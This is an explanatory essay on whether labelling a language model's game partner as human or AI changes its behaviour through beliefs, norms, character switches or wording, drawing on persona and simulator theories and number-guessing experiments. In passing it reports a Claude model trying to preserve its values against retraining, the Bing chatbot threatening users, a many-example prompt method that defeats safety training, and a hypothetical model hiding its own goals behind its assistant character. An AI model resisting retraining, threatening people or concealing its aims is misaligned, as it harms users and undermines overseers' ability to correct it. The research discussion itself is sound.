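# Does telling a language model that its partner is human or AI change the character it plays?

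## What a partner label is and how its effects can be explained

A partner label is the part of a prompt that identifies the other party in a game or conversation to a language model, such as "a human", "another AI agent", or the model's own name. Researchers who study how language models cooperate, bargain and share information often change only this label in the prompt. The model's behaviour often changes too, and there are several quite different explanations.

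In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher gives a model the rules and payoffs of a game, adds "You are playing with a human", and asks it to cooperate or defect. The researcher runs this prompt 100 times, then replaces "a human" with "an AI" and runs it another 100 times. The model cooperates in 80 of the runs with the human label and 30 of the runs with the AI label. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses this kind of design for a number-guessing game. Its three prompts are identical except that they describe the other players as "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you".

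The most obvious explanation for the imagined result is that this model is kinder to humans than to AIs. It could also be that the word "AI" led the model to write as a different sort of character, or that the model predicted less cooperation from an AI. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what produces the model's move.

### Where the default character comes from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of documents, a phase called pre-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what this prediction involves with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly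 wants. Good continuations of the story depend on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, so training on prediction pushes a model towards representing characters' desires and knowledge. A character, or persona, is a coherent set of traits, aims and manner that a model's text expresses.

A language model that has only been pre-trained will continue a quarrel or a recipe as readily as it will answer a question. To make it an assistant, developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's turns. They then adjust the model, in a phase called post-training, to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. This usually produces a helpful and cautious default character, the assistant character.

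Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the model that writes it. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the model itself, but sensible to attribute them to the character, much as a reader can discuss what David wants. It makes most sense to use a player's "beliefs" or "norms" to mean those of the character. The theory of language models as simulators of characters is one attempt to answer the further question of how much of a model's behaviour belongs to any character.

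The text that a model continues usually begins with a system prompt, which a developer or experimenter places before the user's first message. The system prompt in Anthropic's Claude apps gives the current date and encourages certain formatting habits, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Experimenters use system prompts to give the rules of a game, and *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) also uses them for the partner label. One of its system prompts opens with "You will play a game with one other AI agent." The model continues from this sentence as it does from any other text, so the label can affect the continuation through anything that training has tied to those words. One small label could therefore plausibly have several effects at once.

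Experimenters need many runs because the same prompt gives different answers. The software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it allows. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still do not return identical text every time. Kim ran each prompt 50 times per model, and Long and Teplica played 100 games per condition in their two-player studies. With 100 runs per label, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points between two labels roughly one time in twenty, but a gap of 50 points is too large to be due to chance.

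A cooperation rate of 80% does not show whether the model is playing one character or several. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes three ways to think of a language model that stands in for human subjects: as one representative person, as a population from which each answer is a random draw, or as a collection of identities that suitable prompts can bring out. If 80 of 100 runs are cooperative, the model might be playing a single character who leans towards cooperating, or it might be playing a cooperative character in 80 runs and a selfish one in the other 20.

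### The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game

The imagined game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, and score points as follows, with the model's points first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Model defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. The dilemma is that two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the argument for defecting requires each player to know only its own payoffs. A player doesn't need to predict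 what its partner will do.

Let *p* be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating earns 3*p* points on average, and defecting earns 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. The advantage of defecting is 1 + *p*, which is positive for every value of *p*. A player that cares only about its own points should therefore defect against humans and AIs alike, however much it trusts either. The imagined model does not play this way, so either something besides its own points affects its choice or it is not working through the payoffs at all.

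The argument weakens in two common situations. When the same players meet repeatedly, a partner can punish defection later, so even a selfish player has reason to care what sort of partner it faces. When the label names the model itself as the partner, the player may reason that a copy will make the same move. If the two moves must match, the only possible outcomes are 3 points each for cooperating and 1 point each for defecting, so cooperating looks better.

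In a public goods game, each player receives points and privately decides how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. In Long and Teplica's two-player version, each player receives 10 points a round and the multiplier is 1.6. A player gets back only 0.8 points for each point they contribute, but both players end the round with 16 points if they contribute everything and 10 if they contribute nothing.

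### Four explanations of one result

Return to the model that cooperates in 80 runs with "a human" and in 30 with "an AI".

One explanation is a belief update, in which the same character expects different moves from different partners and responds accordingly. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, so expectations can matter in the one-shot game only if the character also cares about something other than points. Suppose it dislikes taking advantage of a cooperative partner, and so values the 5 points from doing so at only 1. Defecting is then worth 1 either way, and cooperating is worth 3*p* on average, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the partner cooperating. The character will therefore cooperate whenever *p* is above one third. If it expects 60% of humans and 20% of AIs to cooperate, it will cooperate with the human and defect against the AI, even though it has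 nothing against AIs. It would cooperate with the AI too if the prompt added that this particular AI nearly always cooperates.

A partner-specific norm can also produce this pattern, with a single character that thinks it owes different treatment to humans and to AIs. Suppose it expects 60% cooperation from both but minds exploiting only humans. Against a human, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 1, as before. Against an AI, the full 5 points count, so defecting is worth 3.4, while cooperating is still worth 1.8. Learning that the AI was more likely to cooperate would make defecting more attractive.

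Experiments with people can separate these two explanations. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared Japanese and American players in a trust game, where the second player moves only after the first has taken the risk of cooperating. The second player then chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the partner. Among Americans, 75% chose the even split with a human partner and 34% with an AI. They already knew that the partner had cooperated, so different expectations about its move cannot explain the difference. Japanese players treated the two kinds of partner more alike: 66% chose the even split with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reported more guilt after exploiting an AI, averaging 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7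 for the Americans. These results are not evidence about language models, but an experimenter can give a model the second move in the same way.

Both of these explanations assume that the model plays the same character under both labels. In a character switch, the label changes which character the model plays. Perhaps a prompt that mentions a human resembles the conversations of post-training, so the model continues it as the considerate assistant. A payoff table with an AI partner may look more like a game theory exercise or a story about rival machines, so the model continues it as a calculating player. Neither character has to treat humans and AIs differently. The assistant might have cooperated with the AI too if the model had played the assistant in that game. Experimenters sometimes ask for a character openly, for instance by telling the model to act as a mathematician (an assigned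 character). In a character switch, the partner label has a similar effect without anyone asking for it.

A character is a whole set of traits, so a switch of character should also change behavior unrelated to the partner, such as tone, willingness to take risks, or the answer to an unrelated question in the same conversation. If the model keeps one character that follows a norm about AIs, there is no reason to expect those changes. This is probably the clearest difference between the two explanations, because cooperation rates alone can look identical whether one character treats AIs worse or a worse character appears when AIs are mentioned.

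The last candidate is a wording effect, in which the label changes how the model interprets the task or its own role in it. The prompt may read like a test whose textbook answer is to defect when the partner is "an AI", and like a social situation when the partner is "a human". Labels can also carry information about the player. Kim's phrase "other AI models" implies that the player is an AI too, while "humans" leaves open whether the player is an AI or another human contestant. Changing the partner label therefore also changes what the prompt implies about the player, unless the experimenter states the player's identity in both prompts.

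Other wording can also change with the label. In Long and Teplica's second set of prompts, the version without a name describes the model as playing "against another AI", and its opening lines refer to "you and your opponent". The version with a name describes it as playing "with" the named model, and its opening lines refer to "everyone" instead. A difference between the two conditions could come from the name or from the more competitive wording in the version without one.

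The four explanations can overlap. A calculating character may also expect less of its partners, so a switch to that character would also change what the model expects. An implied self-label might cause a switch, if the phrase "other AI models" leads the model to write as the kind of AI found in fiction. An experiment can rule out some explanations as the full explanation by holding expectations, the player's stated identity, or the phrasing fixed.

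In many experiments, researchers ask the model to write out its reasoning before it chooses. This reasoning text can suggest which explanation to test, but it can't replace the test. In the imagined game, the model might write "humans often cooperate, so I will too", which looks like a belief update. But Long and Teplica, citing earlier work, caution that such text is not a reliable guide to what produced the decision, and they kept their own analysis of it to a minor part of their study.

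### Why the choice of explanation matters

"This model is kind to humans" describes a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way across different wordings and situations. Consistently treating humans better than AIs would also be a disposition. The imagined experiment used only one game and one phrasing, so it shows a difference in behaviour but not whether that difference would hold in other games or phrasings.

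Suppose a company interprets the result as kindness and has the model negotiate with suppliers by email. Some of the suppliers are people and some are bots, and nobody tells the model which are which.

The company would need a different safeguard for each explanation. If the model follows a partner-specific norm, it will be considerate to any partner that appears human, including a bot posing as one. If the cause was a belief update, a human supplier with a record of hard bargaining should expect no favours. If it was a character switch, the company should worry about its own system prompt, because an instruction to negotiate toughly may already have fixed the character, in which case the word "human" would have little effect. If the whole gap was a wording effect, it may never appear in the emails.

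A more general reason for caution is that a language model's behaviour in one task need not constrain its behaviour in the next. Liang contrasts this with economic theories, whose internal logic constrains what they predict in a new setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the partner label did not change. Three models weighted their own material payoff and their partner's about equally in tasks designed to measure preferences directly, but their choices in strategic games implied less concern for the partner. Anyone who had treated the direct measurements as a fixed trait would have overestimated how generously the models play.

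## The view of language models as simulators of characters, and what it predicts

The idea that a word like "AI" could change which character a model plays comes from a few papers and essays written since 2022. They all hold that training on prediction teaches a model to write many characters, but they differ on how post-training changes that range. This difference matters here because a partner label can only bring out characters that the model can still easily be prompted to play.

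### From predicting text to modelling authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) starts from the fact that training data comes from people who disagree with each other. The data as a whole contradicts itself, but a single document is mostly consistent because it usually has one author with one set of beliefs. To predict the rest of a document well, a model must therefore infer what sort of author wrote it.

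Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten propositions from one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of these articles and had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and the other 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. Halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for the first type, its articles fitted that type 89% of the time.

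It makes little sense to ask what this network believes about a disputed proposition, since its articles take both sides. Andreas argues that the same is true of large models, and that only the agents a model is currently writing have beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continues a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first. The model then corrected Pat's mistake, so it clearly had the physics right in both cases.

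Andreas claims only that models sometimes form partial pictures of an author. The paper opens with a failure in which the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that their mother always made it for them when they were a child.

The partner label "an AI" describes someone other than the character whose words come next, whereas "a physicist" in Pat's story describes that character. The partner label can therefore change the character only if the model has learned which sorts of character tend to deal with which sorts of partner.

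### Simulators and role play

The word "simulator" comes from an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published in September 2022. Earlier writers on AI safety had debated whether it would be safer to build an AI that pursues a goal, one that follows orders, or one that only answers questions. According to *Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Janus argued that language models are none of these, but simulators. A simulator can write characters of all three kinds, much as the same laws of physics govern both people and rocks. A model that predicts text well can also write unkind or foolish characters, since the training text contains plenty of them.

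Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the simulator view to chatbots. They suggest thinking of a chatbot as an actor improvising a role, rather than one who has studied the part in advance. At any point in a conversation, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Following Janus, they describe these characters as being in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over characters.

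Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character works like the object in a game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a chatbot that has written nothing down can answer without picking one, as long as its answers are consistent. If the user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers. If characters do work this way, telling a model "You are playing with a human" makes some characters more likely without fixing one for the rest of the game, and the model's own first sentences will narrow the range further.

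They note that this is easy to avoid in twenty questions by letting the chatbot record its object in a hidden monologue. Many current models write reasoning text before they answer, which could settle the character in much the same way. For example, a model that begins by writing "the rational strategy here is" has ruled out many characters before it makes a move.

Shanahan and colleagues restrict their discussion to models before post-training, but their best-known example is a commercial product, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In February 2023 it threatened some users and declared its love for others. They attribute this behavior to stock characters in fiction, such as the rejected lover and the AI that turns on humans to protect itself. When a conversation starts to resemble one of those stories, the model becomes more likely to play its character. They describe a chatbot as "role-play all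 the way down", meaning that nothing more authentic lies beneath the characters.

### How firmly post-training fixes one character

If post-training left the model with exactly one character, a partner label could not make it switch to another. None of the main texts claims that only one character remains, but their descriptions of the assistant character differ considerably.

The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that developers barely defined the assistant character. When they first asked models to play a helpful AI, the training data contained no examples of one to imitate. A reader's summary in *Jan's Shortform* describes the resulting behaviour as underspecified, with only light constraints from the system message and from training to be helpful, honest and harmless. The character became more detailed as later models were trained on text about AI assistants. In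 comments on the essay, nostalgebraist says that the most noticeable traits of today's assistants are either early, perhaps thoughtless, choices by developers or the models' attempts to fill in what nobody specified.

A developer may train a model at length on how to treat users and hardly at all on how to treat other AIs. The model then has to get the assistant's attitude to AIs from other training data, and stories about AIs are an obvious source. If the model then behaved differently when told its partner was an AI, it would be hard to say whether it was playing a new character or the same character with an attitude the developer had left unspecified.

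Marks and colleagues give post-training a larger role. On their account, a model comes out of pre-training with many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example makes the versions that would have given that reply more probable and the others less probable. The result is still a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and they explicitly deny that it must be one coherent character across contexts. Text in the prompt can shift the distribution further. They argue that this is why safety training can be defeated by a well-known method, filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. With enough of them, the examples become overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

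The closest thing to a label effect among their examples concerns the Terminator films. Researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it behaved like the evil one, so one small detail of context changed the character. But the researchers had used special training to make that character prominent, and an ordinary assistant told that its partner is an AI has had no such training.

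Other evidence suggests that alternative characters survive post-training. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to be impolite. By their scoring, its replies averaged about 3.8 on a scale where 4 means that impoliteness dominates the reply. They then tried to remove the character with a method designed for deleting memorised text. The model became much less able to reproduce its old impolite replies, but it wrote new ones that scored about 3.7. The character was evidently a reusable way of answering rather than a set of memorised replies. However, instructing a model to be rude pushes it towards a character far more strongly than telling it whether its partner is human or AI.

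There is also evidence in the other direction. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message to continue. In it, the user promised a pleasant probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the message, the same model before post-training gave each result a probability of around 50%. The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences seem to have affected what it wrote for another speaker. A ruthless game player written by a post-trained model may likewise be less ruthless than the same character written by a model that has only been pre-trained.

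Some writers suspect that language models have something more stable than any of these characters. *On the functional self of LLMs* raises the possibility of a lasting cluster of values and tendencies, separate from both the trained assistant and the characters a prompt can request. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay points to an experiment in which a Claude model tried to preserve its values against retraining, and takes it as some evidence that a character had become deeply ingrained. An observation in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* may count against this view. Based on impressions rather than measurements, nostalgebraist reports that assistants feel less coherent as models become more capable, while older chat models seem strikingly uniform.

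Marks and colleagues also leave open whether characters account for all of a model's behavior. At one extreme, the model has no goals of its own, and every goal in its output belongs to some character. At the other, the model has its own goals and hides them behind the assistant character. In between is a "router", a simple mechanism for choosing characters that post-training creates. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, although no single character has that goal. A router could also respond to a label that identifies the partner as human or AI. The model would then change character because post-training had rewarded the change, rather than because of stories about AIs.

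### The view as a formula

One formula can express all of these positions. Let *C*(*L*) be the share of runs in which a model cooperates under partner label *L*. Then

*C*(*L*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*L*) × *c*ₖ(*L*)

Here *w*ₖ(*L*) is the weight of character *k*, the probability that the model plays it under label *L*, and *c*ₖ(*L*) is the rate at which that character cooperates. The weights add up to 1. A model with one fixed character puts all its weight on that character, and a model straight out of pre-training spreads its weight over many characters.

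In a hypothetical example, a model plays one of two characters, an assistant that cooperates 90% of the time or a strategist that cooperates 10% of the time, whoever the partner is. The probability that it plays the assistant is 0.8 when it is told its partner is human and 0.3 when it is told its partner is an AI. The model then cooperates with humans in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of runs, and with AIs in 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%. It appears to favour humans by 40 percentage points, even though each character treats humans and AIs the same.

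Ordinary inference from the training text could produce this difference in weights. Suppose the two characters appear in equally many scenes, and the partner is a human in 64% of the assistant's scenes and 16% of the strategist's, and an AI in the rest. A reader who opens a random scene and sees a human partner should put the probability that the character is the assistant at 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. If the partner is an AI, the probability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.84) = 0.3. A model that predicts text well would weight the characters the same way, even if no one had trained it to treat AIs differently.

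A single character who cooperates with 74% of humans and 34% of AIs would produce the same data. If each run is a fresh conversation with one choice, more runs can't distinguish the two accounts, because on either one, each run with the human label is one draw with a 74% chance of cooperation.

Marks and colleagues describe a similar puzzle about lying. A developer trains a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it might switch, for that topic only, to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, so he is telling the truth. The denials look the same, but a follow-up question could tell the two apart if it comes within the same answer and before any switch back. For example, Alice should be able to name the winner of the 2022 football World Cup, but Bob should not.

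Real models may well combine both kinds of change. The gap between two labels divides exactly into two parts:

*C*(human) − *C*(AI) = Σₖ (change in weight of *k*) × (average cooperation rate of *k*) + Σₖ (average weight of *k*) × (change in cooperation rate of *k*)

Each average is over the two labels. The first sum is the part due to a switch of character, and the second is the part due to changes in behavior within characters, including those from belief updates and partner-specific norms. A wording effect can contribute to either sum.

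Suppose the assistant cooperates with 90% of humans but only 70% of AIs, the strategist cooperates with 10% of both, and the assistant's weight falls from 0.8 with humans to 0.5 with AIs. Cooperation then drops from 74% to 40%. Of this 34-point drop, 21 points come from the change in weights (0.3 × 80 − 0.3 × 10) and 13 from the change in the assistant's conduct (0.65 × 20). This split depends partly on convention. If the effect of the weights is calculated from the cooperation rates for humans instead of the average rates, the weights account for 24 points and the assistant's conduct for 10.

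Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, use nearly the same formula for prompts that describe a persona. They call its two parts persona selection and persona realization, and allow a continuous range of characters where the example has two. They also assume that a persona description has no further effect once the character is selected. This is sensible for an instruction to act as a responsible professional, but applied to a partner label, it would make the whole gap a character switch by definition. A partner label fits better in what they call the task context, which can influence both parts of their formula.

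### Measurements that could separate the explanations

A cooperation rate for each label is not enough to recover the two parts, so an experimenter has to change the game or measure something else. The explanations disagree about what several such changes would do to the gap between labels:

| Change to the experiment | Belief update | Partner-specific norm | Character switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the partner's move before the model chooses | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains |
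| Measure an unrelated choice in the same conversation | No gap in that choice | No gap in that choice | Gap in that choice too |
| Fix the character firmly in the system prompt | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |

The choice of game can help separate a change of character from a change in expectations about the partner. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player has no reason to change its move based on what it expects an independent partner to do. Expectations do matter in a guessing game where the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average guess. A player who expects an average of 30 should guess about 20, and one who expects everyone to choose 0 should choose 0. Even a selfish character that stays the same should therefore respond to the label in such a game, so a difference in guesses between the human and AI labels, however large, is weak evidence of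 a character switch.

Stating the partner's move rules out different expectations about that move, but the character's other beliefs about humans and AIs may still differ. It may doubt that points are any use to an AI, which could make it cooperate less even when it knows the AI's move. An experimenter could address this by saying in both prompts that the partner's points go to the same charity. If cooperation still differed after both changes, the difference would be hard to explain by beliefs, but it could still come from a norm or from a switch to a different character.

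The most direct way to separate those two is to test the model on an unrelated choice. Marks and colleagues argue that training can spread from one trait to another because traits come in bundles. A model trained to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people, since a person who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in general. By the same reasoning, a prompt that brings out the strategist should bring out the strategist's other habits too. Suppose the assistant takes the safe option in an unrelated gamble 70% of the time and the strategist 30%. With the weights above, the model will take the safe option in 62% of runs with a human partner and 42% of runs with an AI partner, although the partner has no stake in the gamble. Its tone and self-descriptions should shift in the same direction.

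The character should also show up within conversations, even under a single label. Suppose the model makes two separate choices in one conversation with a human label, and that each character makes them independently. The two accounts then predict different combinations:

| Two choices, human label | Two characters | One character at 74% |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates both times | 65% | 55% |
| Cooperates once | 18% | 38% |
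| Defects both times | 17% | 7% |

If the model switches between characters, its choices within a conversation will match more often than expected by chance. But models often stay consistent with what they have already written, which would also make the choices match. Pairing cooperation with something like the gamble is therefore a better test than two rounds of the same game, because consistency with the first choice doesn't dictate the second.

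If a system prompt fixes the character by telling the model to play a ruthless trader throughout, that character may include opinions about AIs. Any remaining gap between how the model treats human and AI partners would then reflect the trader and might never appear in the model's default behaviour. To check for a wording effect, researchers can rephrase the task several times while keeping the human and AI labels unchanged. If the gap comes and goes with the phrasing, it probably has little to do with the partner.

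### The objection that the view can fit any result

If the assistant character cooperates 90% of the time and the strategist 10%, suitable weights on the two will reproduce any pair of cooperation rates between 10% and 90%. If an experiment finds a rate outside that range, a defender of the view can add a more extreme character, so a critic can fairly ask what result would count against the view.

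Marks and colleagues say their theory would be undermined by behaviour extremely unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona in the training data, though they concede that it is often hard to judge whether a behaviour qualifies. In one of their examples, an assistant says that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect, then says it is correct and apologises for the confusion, which people rarely do. Their best guess is that the model is failing to combine two traits of the character it is playing, helpfulness and a tendency to say no to trick questions. That may be right, but it is difficult to refute the theory with odd behaviour if such behaviour can be explained as a character played badly.

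An experimenter can answer this by committing to the characters before looking at the results. They can explicitly ask the model to play the assistant and then the strategist, and record how each one cooperates, gambles and writes. The cooperation rate under a partner label then determines each character's weight, and the weights predict how the model gambles and writes under that label. Suppose a third label, "a copy of you", gives 50% cooperation. The assistant's weight must then be 0.5, so the model must take the safe option in 50% of runs. If it does so in 70%, the account with these two characters is wrong.

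A defender of this view could add a third character to fit the results. That is reasonable once, if the same three characters then predict behaviour in other games, but it explains nothing if every new game needs a new character. A more serious problem is that the strategist a model plays when asked to may differ from the one it plays when told whether its partner is human or AI. A prediction could then fail because the wrong strategist was measured.

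So the objection holds against the loose form of the view, in which someone sees selfish play and infers a selfish character, but not against a version with a short list of characters and rates measured beforehand.

### The objection that one character can be conditional

The second objection comes from personality psychology. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that a person's character consists partly of stable "if-then" patterns. One child may reliably become aggressive when an adult gives a warning but not when another child teases them, while a second child may do the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive on average and still have different personalities. On this view, variation between situations is part of a person's character, so the first child does not become someone else when responding to an adult.

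By the same reasoning, a model that cooperates with 74% of humans and 34% of AIs might have one stable character with a rule about partners. This possibility also weakens the test with unrelated choices. Many people are formal and cautious with their manager but relaxed and reckless with their friends. Their tone, self-description and appetite for risk all change together, yet they remain the same person. If a model switches characters, its behavior should shift broadly with the partner label, but a broad shift doesn't prove that it switched.

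A better test is to change the partner after the first move. Suppose the invented model cooperates once with a human, and the experimenter then announces that the next partner is an AI. A single character following a rule should cooperate with the AI 34% of the time. If there are two characters, the first move is evidence about which one is playing. It raises the assistant's weight from 0.8 to about 0.97, and the new label, if it counts for as much as before, lowers the weight only to about 0.94. The model should then cooperate about 85% of the time. This follows from the picture of improvised theatre, where the text so far constrains the character more than any one new detail does.

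An experimenter can also ask the model, while it is playing a human, how it would treat an AI. A character with a stable rule should describe that rule, and its answers should imply cooperating about 34% of the time. In the other account, neither character distinguishes between partners, so each would describe its usual behaviour and the answers would average 74%. This test is the weaker of the two because models may describe themselves inaccurately, and a question that mentions an AI may itself shift the weights.

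If a model switches to a less cooperative character whenever its partner is called "an AI", across wordings and games, the model has a stable disposition to treat AIs worse, even though none of its characters has one. Anyone who cares only about the cooperation rate could rely on this disposition as much as on one that belonged to a single character. The difference matters when the model has other tasks in the same conversation. If the word "AI" in a supplier's email makes the model play a strategist, a company also needs to worry about the advice that the assistant then gives its own staff.

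## Number-guessing games against humans and AIs

In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If a model guesses differently when its opponents are labeled human rather than AI, that is only weak evidence that it has switched characters, since a change in what it expects of its opponents can be enough to change its guess. The guesses show those expectations fairly directly, but the largest experiment on human and AI labels in this game has been interpreted much more boldly, as evidence that the models are self-aware.

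### Steps of reasoning

A player who expects the others to guess at random should expect an average of about 50 and guess two-thirds of that, 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2. After *k* steps of this reasoning, the guess is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which falls below 1 at the tenth step and approaches 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can do better by changing only their own guess, so 0 is the game's Nash equilibrium.

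Against real people, 0 is usually a bad guess. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) collects results from earlier experiments with human players. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, students averaged 36.7 and nobody chose 0. In a later experiment with groups of 18, first-year students averaged 29.3 and people at game theory conferences averaged 19.0.

These averages allow a rough calculation of the best guess. A player's own number counts towards the average, so it moves the target slightly. If there are *n* players and the others average *m*, the guess that lands exactly on the target is

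*g* = 2(*n* − 1)*m* / (3*n* − 2)

With 18 players, this makes the best guess 24 against Nagel's students, 19 against the first-year students, 12 against the conference audience, and 0 against opponents who all guess 0. A player who only wants to win should therefore guess around 20 against ordinary people and much lower against anyone it expects to reason further.

### Three labels and 28 models

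In October 2025, Kim gave this game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played 50 times against "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you", for a total of 4,200 runs. Kim prompted the models to reason before guessing, and set any adjustable reasoning budget at or near the maximum.

Kim sorted the models into three profiles, mainly by their median guesses. These are some of the results:

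| Profile | Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops to 0 against AIs | o1 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower against AIs, but not 0 for both labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| No clear difference, or an odd order | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
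| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| | GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve models fit the first profile, nine the second and seven the third. Four of the seven gave the same median guess under every label: 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 22 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0 for GPT-4.1 nano. The first three numbers are almost exactly the guesses that zero, one and two steps of reasoning produce, and the last is the equilibrium, so these models seem to have reasoned to a fixed depth whoever the opponent was.

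Kim calls the 21 models in the first two profiles self-aware. The typical model in this group guessed 20 against humans and 0 under both AI labels. From this, Kim concludes that self-awareness emerges as models become more advanced, and that self-aware models rank themselves as most rational, then other AIs, then humans.

### What different expectations can explain

A change in the model's beliefs about its opponent is enough to produce this pattern. Guessing 20 is close to optimal against ordinary people, and guessing 0 is optimal against perfect reasoners. A single character that wants to win and expects AIs to reason more than humans would therefore guess 20 against humans and 0 against AIs.

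A model's expectation about its opponents can be wrong. When told they were playing "other AI models", the 28 models guessed about 8.6 on average. If they had actually played each other, the best guess would have been about 6, so the models that guessed 0 overestimated their opponents.

Models also change their guesses when every opponent is human. Alekseenko and colleagues told five models that their 23 opponents had either low or high scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The winning number was again two thirds of the average, and each model played 50 times against each group:

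| Model | Mean guess against low scorers | Mean guess against high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.4 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.1 | 0.5 |

Four of the five models lowered their guesses by 19 to 25 points, about as much as the typical model in Kim's self-aware group did when the opponents changed from humans to AIs. The opponents' supposed skill can therefore affect guesses as much as whether they are humans or AIs.

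Each model was also told that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. So a model facing high scorers was in effect told that it was one too, which is close to assigning it a character. It may have guessed lower because it expected more of its opponents, because it was playing a cleverer character, or both.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) avoids this problem by casting the model as the same rational player throughout and changing only the description of the opponent. It also uses games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one, two players each name a number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points, plus 24 more for naming exactly 2 less than the other player. An opponent who doesn't reason names 70, so the best reply is 68, the best reply to that is 66, and so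 on.

Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro made exactly the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, against opponents described as reasoning up to nine steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in only 41% to 54% of trials, but was within one step of the right reasoning depth in at least 91%. So current models can greatly adjust their play based on what they are told about an opponent, even when their assigned character stays the same.

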